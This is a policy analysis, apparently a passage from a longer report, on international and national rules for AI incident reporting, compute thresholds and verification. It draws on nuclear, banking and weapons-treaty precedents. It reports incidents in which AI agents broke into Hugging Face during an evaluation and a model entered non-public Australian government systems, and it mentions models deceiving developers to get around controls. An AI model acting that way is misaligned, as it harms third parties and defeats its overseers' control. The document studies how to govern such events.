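AI protocols would need a different trigger from the one in the nuclear model. Radioactive dust sets off alarms in other countries, so a government that hides a reactor accident is likely to be found out. An AI system that escapes from a test may leave no trace that a foreign government could recognise, and the victim may blame ordinary hackers. A duty that starts only when harm crosses a border would therefore start too late or never. It would be better for the duty to start when a developer loses control of a model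 outside the environment set up for it, regardless of the damage.

Protocols also need carefully chosen reporting deadlines. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks give a state 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify the organisation if the event may be an international emergency. These separate limits leave time to rule out a false alarm without letting the assessment go on indefinitely.

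### The Paris Call

Reporting is one of three subjects of the Paris Call, the declaration that France hosted on 9 November 2026. The official text that the Government of the Netherlands published lists the nine governments already named and nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. In a press report the day after the signing, Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. The tenth, the Japanese developer Sakana AI, isn't on the Dutch list. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

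Governments, researchers and developers are "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They look to an existing network of government testing bodies to make methods and results easier to compare. That network is the closest equivalent in the text to Montreal's expert panels. The text sets no dates for any of these commitments.

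Developers accept the most concrete duties. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The shutdown promise covers training and internal use as well as models on sale, so companies can no longer treat an unreleased model as a private matter. The promise on outside evaluation is weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already gives evaluators little access could continue to do so.

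Governments promise less. They commit to offer confidential channels where employees can raise concerns without retaliation, and they "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage. All signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this commitment requires nothing in a country whose authorities have done neither.

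The wording on incidents is firm on the general commitment but weaker on the details. Governments, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and they call rapid alert systems "essential". But the text doesn't say who will build these systems or by when. The signatories only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, of sharing timely information on serious ones, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A signatory could fulfil this last point by exploring a mechanism and deciding that it wouldn't help.

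The French safety group CeSIA complains that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc's report notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are correct, although penalties would have been of little use because most of the text is too vague for anyone to tell when a signatory has violated it. The Vienna Convention was no more specific, as the Call's defenders can fairly point out, but it included a procedure for adding protocols. The Paris Call has no such procedure and doesn't schedule another meeting.

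### The US–China incident channel

The agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents is one sentence long. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the White House version, in which the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's term. The Chinese version uses "AI" instead but is otherwise the same.

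Before the September summit, the United States had proposed a notification mechanism to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, covering significant incidents and greater transparency, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described the proposal as covering incidents that threaten national security. This is the only public hint of what would trigger a notification, and neither government's announcement included it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

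Bessent had said in September that officials would discuss the protocols in Shenzhen in November. A week before that meeting, he said the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving either country's models, but he didn't give a start date or explain how alerts would be handled, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, there was still no stated threshold for sending an alert, plan for staffing the channel or procedure for following up.

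The Shenzhen summit on 19 November doesn't seem to have settled specific duties on AI safety. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination on AI's security risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific safety mechanism. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump telling NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition". This was a small change from September, when he was reluctant to add any guardrails.

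After returning home, Bessent singled out a different result. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is another general promise, and its effect depends on what counts as "major" and how much a human must do to be "involved". The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

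It may be unfair to criticize the channel for having no trigger, because the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which commentators often mention as a precedent, didn't have one either. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline said only that it was for emergencies and left each leader to decide what counted as one. But its annex specified the equipment in detail, including the cable's route and the number of teleprinters, and the line was working within about ten weeks. Eight years later, in 1971, the two governments added a specific duty to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could risk war.

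Washington and Beijing could follow the same order, as long as they set up the hotline. A hotline lets a president call but doesn't oblige him to when he would rather keep quiet. That is a serious limitation for AI accidents, which are embarrassing and may reveal what a country's best models can do. EconoTimes cites a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

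It isn't even clear which line an official should use in that case. At the September summit the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an American model got into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might turn first to its generals, while the American who knew it was an accident tried to reach someone on the other channel.

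Set against the nuclear convention, both AI texts leave most of the seven questions open:

| Part | Nuclear accident convention | Paris Call | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release that could matter for safety in another state | "Serious cyber and AI control incidents", undefined | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", undefined |
| Who must act | State responsible for the facility or company | Nobody in particular | Each government, office unnamed |
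| Deadline | "Forthwith" | "Timely" | None published |
| Content | Eight kinds of information | Unspecified | None published |
| Recipient | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | Companies or governments, unspecified | The other government, office unnamed |
| What follows | Updates and answers to questions | Unspecified | None published |
| Updating | IAEA manual, or amendment of the treaty | No procedure | None published, but further summits planned |

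### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Neither the Paris Call nor the US–China channel existed yet, but we can test both by asking what each would have required in this case.

The Paris Call commits its signatories to reporting "serious cyber and AI control incidents", which clearly include this one, but it doesn't specify who must report, to whom or how soon. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both signed since the incident. Had OpenAI signed earlier, it could still have told only Hugging Face, or told nobody until it had finished its own inquiry, and described either as timely. Its home government isn't a signatory. The promise of a shutdown mechanism would have been more relevant than the reporting commitment, since it covers internal use. OpenAI would have needed a way to stop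 the agents, though the text doesn't specify how quickly it would have had to use it.

With the US–China channel in place, the American government might have warned the Chinese government. But OpenAI would first have had to tell Washington, and the agreement puts no duty on companies. An official would then have had to decide whether the incident was serious enough to justify a warning. It might not have met the test that Lim and Kok describe, because one American company's agents breaking into another company headquartered in New York isn't an obvious threat to national security. But Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face and engineers all over the world download software from it, so tampering there could have spread to China within hours. Sensible officials could disagree about whether the incident was serious enough, and no published text settles the question.

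Even an official who wanted to warn Beijing would have had a reason to hesitate, because the most useful warning explains how the agents got in, which is also what a rival would most like to know. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggests in EconoTimes that cooperation could start with limited exchanges that leave out sensitive details. That would often be enough for a first alert, since a company that runs similar systems needs to know that something has happened, when, and what to check.

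A protocol based on the nuclear example could have covered this case in a few lines. It could have required a developer to tell its own government within 24 hours of learning that a model had reached someone else's systems without permission, and that government to tell every state with users at risk within another 24 hours. If OpenAI had found out at nine on a Monday morning, the US government would have known by nine on Tuesday, and the French and Chinese governments by nine on Wednesday. The first message would have given the time, the platform, whether the agents had stopped and what users should check, but not the method. A fuller report could have followed two weeks later. These deadlines are hypothetical and may be too short for a small developer, but they would make it clear to every government when one of them had missed a deadline.

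An earlier incident more clearly crossed a border. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed. Australia backed the September Call but isn't on the official list for Paris and isn't part of the channel between Washington and Beijing. Even if both texts had been in force that month, neither would have entitled Australia to be notified.

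## National regulation that binds the companies

An agreement between states does not normally bind the companies that train AI models. Those companies will report incidents, test models before release and give outside evaluators access only if they volunteer to or national law requires it.

### From an international text to a fine

A promise made at a summit changes what engineers do only if a legislature turns it into a statute that gives companies specific duties. A regulator must then apply the statute, and companies that neglect their duties must face penalties.

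Statutes often require less than the earlier promises did. At Seoul, companies promised to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. California's law makes a developer publish its thresholds and follow its own policy, but doesn't require that policy to include holding back a model that exceeds them. In a federal country, the laws may also come from states rather than from the national government that signed the agreement. The US government backed the Seoul statements, but the American laws that followed came from California, New York and Illinois.

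A regulator needs staff who can judge whether a safety framework makes sense, and the companies want to hire the same people. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Scott Singer led, gives advice on carrying out California's law. By the time it came out, one of its writers had joined the state office that receives incident reports, another had joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

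Even a well-staffed regulator can't enforce a duty in an important case that its definition leaves out, as California found in July 2026. And if the fine is small, breaking a duty may cost a company less than complying. Suppose a company with revenue of $20 billion a year would lose $50 million by holding back a model for a month to finish its tests. With a maximum fine of $1 million, it would save money by skipping the tests even if it were certain to pay. With a maximum of 3% of revenue, or $600 million, skipping them would lose money on average once the chance of paying the full fine exceeded about 8% (50 ÷ 600). These are roughly the Californian and European maximums, although a company would also have to consider lawsuits and its reputation.

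### The Basel accord of 1988

Banking supervisors have the longest experience of turning a non-binding international text into national rules. In July 1988 a committee of central bankers and supervisors from twelve rich countries, meeting in Basel, agreed on how much capital an international bank should hold. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. By the end of 1992, each bank was to hold capital equal to at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Government bonds from rich countries counted at 0% of their value, home mortgages at 50% and loans to companies at 100%. A bank with 100 million of each therefore had 150 million of weighted assets and needed 12 million of capital.

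The committee had no legal authority, but the European Community wrote the standard into directives in 1989, American regulators issued it as a rule the same year, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of it.

Governments adopted the capital rule partly because they wanted safer banks. It also helped that the supervisors who negotiated the agreement could carry it out, since in several of these countries they already had the power to issue capital rules. The United States and Britain also pushed for it. In 1983 the US Congress had told its regulators to raise capital requirements and press other countries to do the same, partly because American banks feared competition from Japanese rivals with much less capital. American and British supervisors announced a joint standard in January 1987, and other governments worried that New York and London would apply it to foreign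 banks. The whole committee had a draft before the end of the year. Later, lenders began to treat 8% capital as a sign of a sound bank, which gave banks in countries far from the negotiations a reason to want the rule too.

Average capital at large banks in the main member countries rose from 9.3% of weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, according to a working group of the committee. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because banks had just been through a debt crisis and investors wanted them to hold more capital.

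The committee didn't start grading its members' rules until 2012, after it had revised the standard twice. Teams of supervisors from other countries now compare each member's regulations with the Basel text, clause by clause. Several members, including Switzerland and Brazil, corrected their rules while the assessors were still at work. The EU did not, and in 2014 the assessors graded it "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, partly because it had exempted its banks from a capital charge on many derivative trades with companies, pension funds and governments. The EU has kept that exemption. Under peer review, members seem to have corrected oversights much more easily than they reversed deliberate choices.

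Banks subject to the same rule in national law still applied it differently. From 2004, the Basel standard allowed large banks to estimate risks with their own models. In 2013 the Basel Committee gave 32 banks an identical imaginary portfolio and asked how much capital they would hold against it. Their answers differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. Companies that write their own AI safety frameworks have at least as much room to reach different answers about the same danger.

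The 2008 crisis exposed a worse problem, which was that many banks complied with the accord while it was becoming less effective. Lehman Brothers reported core capital of 11% by the Basel measure, well over twice the minimum, five days before it went bankrupt. Under the 1988 weights, a promise to lend for less than a year required no capital. Banks therefore moved mortgages into separate companies and backed those companies with credit lines of 364 days. The banks still bore much of the risk, but their capital ratios hardly reflected it. They might have failed sooner without the accord, and the standing committee did agree on much tougher rules by 2010, but only in response to the crisis.

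Governments can't simply copy this for AI. Bank supervisors in 1988 already had inspectors, legal powers and decades of records on failed banks, whereas most AI safety institutes can't order a developer to do anything.

### How one Seoul promise became law

Governments have written the Seoul promise to publish and follow a safety framework into law more extensively than any other AI pledge. Companies kept the voluntary version unevenly, as the record since 2023 shows.

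The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, includes rules for general-purpose models that negotiators added after ChatGPT appeared. Since 2 August 2025, these rules have applied to anyone who puts such a model on the EU market. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

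The Act leaves the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code agrees to write a safety framework, give it to the EU's AI Office, follow it and keep it up to date. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Experts write the standard and the law gives companies a reason to adopt it, a combination similar to the one that suited Basel.

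The EU has postponed parts of the Act, but not the duties on frontier developers. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to move the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts to August 2028. The Commission gained the power to fine frontier developers only on 2 August 2026, and models already on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had this power for four months, less time than a contested investigation usually takes, so it is too early to judge much from its fines about how strict it will be.

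California enacted an AI safety law on its second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 because it applied strict standards based on a model's size, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A working group he had convened then recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was rebuilding a smaller bill, SB 53, around public disclosure (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Industry lobbying weakened that bill too, at the expense of its safety and liability provisions, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

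Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report certain incidents. Unlike under the Seoul commitments, a company that violates its own framework now breaks the law. But it can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, SB 53 didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to unilaterally stop training.

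New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was originally stricter than California's law. Hochul and the legislature agreed to bring the two laws close together, with lower fines than legislators had first approved. The act gives companies less time to report incidents than California's law does, and it creates an oversight office inside the department that supervises New York's banks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

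Illinois went further in July 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

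On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state agency to create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from doing certain audits after that date. The provisions that StateScoop and Xinhua describe regulate auditors. Neither account mentions a new duty on developers to hire an auditor, like the one Illinois created, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) refers to required audits.

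| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | California audit laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Auditors who check compliance with state law |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce severe risks, test, secure, report | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models | Much the same as SB 53 | Register and meet standards of independence |
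| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None |
| Main sanction | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Exclusion of unregistered auditors |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Register due by January 2029 |

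The White House accord calls for six companies to hire auditors by the end of 2026, two years before California must have a list of qualified auditors.

### The first test of SB 53

California's SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law did not cover the attack, and its author, Wiener, called that a mistake, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

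The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps to explain the gap. A developer's loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack by hundreds of agents on another company's servers could meet neither set of conditions if nobody was hurt. The definition was probably meant to spare the state from handling many trivial reports.

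A month later OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. That allegation sounds more like a claim of negligence than a complaint about a missing report.

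Legislators and a company both acted within weeks of an incident, after years of argument had produced a compromise. But a court case over an attack in July may take years, and a reporting duty would have been useful on the day of the attack.

### Washington against the states

The American state laws may not last. Under the US Constitution, a federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and the technology industry would prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But in December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other departments to use federal grants to put pressure on the states.

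An executive order can direct federal officials, but it can't repeal a state's statute. A federal agency's rule can override state law where Congress has given the agency that power, but Congress hasn't done so for frontier AI in general. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has fought each of these moves, that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. That is right about an executive order alone but too broad about agencies.

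In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed that Congress itself suspend state laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would freeze state laws on AI development and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

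Federal override of state laws need not mean weaker regulation. Two audits a year would be more than any of the three states requires, and a federal regulator could deal with foreign governments, which California's emergency office is badly placed to do. The danger is an override that takes effect immediately while the federal duties are delayed for lack of rules, staff and money. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither the override nor the duties.

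Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, which leaked in October after the company sent it to a few congressional offices. Both sides disliked it. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought it conceded far too much. Anthropic's head of federal affairs explained that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some things it would ultimately want. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that people who circulate a bill are telling Congress what they are asking for.

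Voters may decide some of this. Three-quarters of Americans think AI companies haven't done enough to prevent major damage, according to a September Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by The News International.

### China, Britain and Japan

China already has something close to the mandatory testing that leaders asked for in the September Call. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. But the assessment focuses on whether the model produces forbidden content, especially political content. China's official guidance on AI safety discusses loss of human control but doesn't require companies to test for it. Because China already has a regulator, a duty to undergo assessment and penalties for companies that don't comply, it could add tests for dangerous capabilities faster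 than most countries if its leaders wanted to.

Britain's AI safety institute, by contrast, is among the most capable in the world at testing frontier models, but it has no legal power to demand access to them. The government announced in July 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, then repeatedly put this off. Developers cooperate because they find the tests useful or want good relations with the government, and either reason could disappear.

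Under Japan's AI promotion act of 2025, companies should cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harm and give advice, but the act sets no penalties. Until Japan and Britain adopt safety standards for frontier models, the promise in the Paris Call to comply with national standards will add little in either country.

### Compute as a legal threshold

The EU, California and New York all use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models to regulate. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations leaves little room for dispute. For years, training compute was also a fair guide to what a model could do.

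On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with considerably fewer. They included models that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese press report on the statement, he also blamed reliance on this threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If he is right, a wider definition of an incident would not have been enough to bring the attack under SB 53.

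The figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov noted there that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, so it would still need a framework. But the duties to report on new models and on incidents apply to each frontier model separately. A company could therefore sell a cheaper model that is nearly as capable as its best one but below the threshold, and that model would be exempt from those duties.

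Better methods explain much of the gap between compute and capability. After a model has learned to predict text (pretraining), developers train it further by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, doesn't depend on this second stage. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are of loss rather than compute, and the test conditions varied, but they suggest that any measure taken from one part of training will miss much of what makes a model capable.

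Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, and McCandlish expects it to cover more Claude models than models from most rivals. Sacks objects that this is about 100 times below the compute of leading models and would burden small developers while benefiting rich ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He and McCandlish could both be right, because some developers may need far more compute than others to reach a similar level. California's revenue test already addresses most of Sacks's concern, since a start-up earning less than $500 million is exempt from the heaviest duties however much compute it uses.

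Lowering the threshold would only help for a while. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after. A threshold ten times lower would last an extra 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). If the compute needed fell to a sixth every year, it would last an extra 1.3 years.

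The EU can change which models its rules cover more easily than California can. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, provided it is capable enough. It can also change the threshold without new legislation, much as members of the Montreal Protocol adjust their limits. In California, a state department will recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

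OpenAI wants Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" requirements instead, according to Xinhua. These would target dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, and testing it afterwards carries its own risk, since the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation. A compute threshold is still useful for determining early on when a company must notify the regulator and secure its systems. Capability tests could then decide which duties apply, and a revenue or spending test could cover a rich developer that has learned to train with little compute.

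### The case against regulating early

Those who want to wait share Wildeford's worry about writing rules for a technology that nobody understands well. The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in 1980. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but can't foresee the harm, and by the time they see it, change has become expensive. Ziosi applies this dilemma to frontier AI, where acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies and acting too late may leave people exposed to harm.

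The compute threshold supports the opponents' case. President Biden's officials chose 10²⁶ as the trigger for reporting to the government in an October 2023 order. Trump revoked the order, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept the number, and it will take effect in New York a month after Anthropic explained that most of its new models fall below it. The Business Software Alliance made a related complaint about California's audit laws, telling legislators that a separate Californian regime would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing, Xinhua reports.

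Defenders of SB 53 reply that it was written for this uncertainty. According to Ziosi, the law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence and allows officials to verify it, so that later rules can draw on that evidence. A disclosure duty can also be repealed with little disruption if it turns out to be useless. This argument is weaker for a detailed technical standard, because companies may spend years and a lot of money building their systems around it.

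Regulation also works only if the reporting duty produces the evidence. SB 53 missed the most important incident of its first year, so California learned about the attack without the report the law was supposed to provide. This is a reason to define reporting duties broadly from the start, even if that leads to some tedious reports about incidents that prove harmless.

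## Checking whether promises are kept

A regulator can usually demand records from a domestic company it suspects, but a government has no such power over a developer in another country. Governments must therefore agree in advance on how to check whether each side is keeping its promise. They also need to detect violations quickly, because an agreement can fail even if every violation is eventually discovered.

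### Why slow detection can undo an agreement

Suppose two states agree to restrain their developers. In each period, say a quarter of a year, each state gets 3 as long as both keep the deal. A state that cheats while its partner keeps the deal gets 5. When the partner finds out, the deal collapses and each state gets 1 per period from then on.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much a government cares about the future. Let *d* be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one, so that if *d* is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next quarter is worth 9 now. Keeping the deal forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). If the partner takes *L* periods to discover the cheating, the cheat gets 5 for *L* periods and 1 in every period after that, which is worth (5 − 4*d*ᴸ)/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating only if

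*d*ᴸ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

| Periods before discovery (*L*) | Lowest *d* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

A government with a *d* of 0.7 would keep a deal if cheating would be exposed within a quarter, but would break the same deal if exposure would take a year.

Delay in detecting cheating does more damage when a technology moves fast, because the deal is less likely to last. A fairly patient government, with a *d* of 0.95 per quarter, would keep the deal even if cheating took 13 quarters to discover. If there is also a 20% chance each quarter that a breakthrough settles the race or makes the agreement obsolete, the government's *d* falls to 0.76 (0.95 × 0.8), and it will keep the deal only if cheating would be discovered within two quarters.

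Cheating is even harder to deter when it brings a lasting lead. If the cheat is so far ahead when discovered that it still gets 3 a period after the collapse, the right-hand side of the condition becomes 2/2 = 1, and no government that discounts the future at all will restrain itself. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that this could happen with AI if monitors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, when it is too late to stop the run.

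Unpredictable checks help a little. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching a cheat each quarter, they take four quarters on average. But because they may catch the cheat in the first quarter, restraint requires a *d* of only 0.80, compared with 0.84 when detection always takes four quarters.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the online journal Just Security, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the game above, that holds only if both governments are patient enough, given how well they can detect cheating. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can build a system that detects cheating quickly.

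### Two weapons conventions, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union, which had a veto, joined the convention while expanding a secret germ weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

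In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the real cause but couldn't prove it. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 described the programme. In 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme had existed. In the game, a delay that long, 68 quarters, would deter only a government with a *d* of about 0.99.

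Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. The talks broke down. Governments took the subject up again in December 2022, when they set up a working group on issues including compliance and verification. The group was to finish before the next review conference, due by 2027, and by the end of 2025 if possible. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention. He proposed an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but nobody has yet shown that such a system would work.

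The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors monitored their destruction, which ended in July 2023 when the United States eliminated the last of its stock. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants to check that nobody is diverting ingredients to weapons.

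The inspectors have had much less success with weapons that members did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it.

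To uncover hidden stocks, the convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states don't use this right when a great power backs the suspect. They want an AI treaty to trigger some inspections automatically when monitors detect unexplained computing activity, so that no government has to make the accusation.

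Comparing the chemical and biological weapons conventions somewhat overstates what inspectors achieved. The United States and Russia held more than nine-tenths of the declared chemical stocks, and Washington and Moscow had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of them. Inspectors probably didn't cause that decision, but they let each side see that the other was carrying it out, which nobody could do for the Soviet biological weapons laboratories.

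### Questionnaires, peer review and audits

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. These methods differ considerably in how much outsiders must take on trust.

A company's own account requires the most trust. In October 2023 the G7 countries issued a code of conduct for AI developers under the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework for the code. Developers answer a standard questionnaire on seven subjects, including how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't check whether they are true. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and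 firms that train no frontier models.

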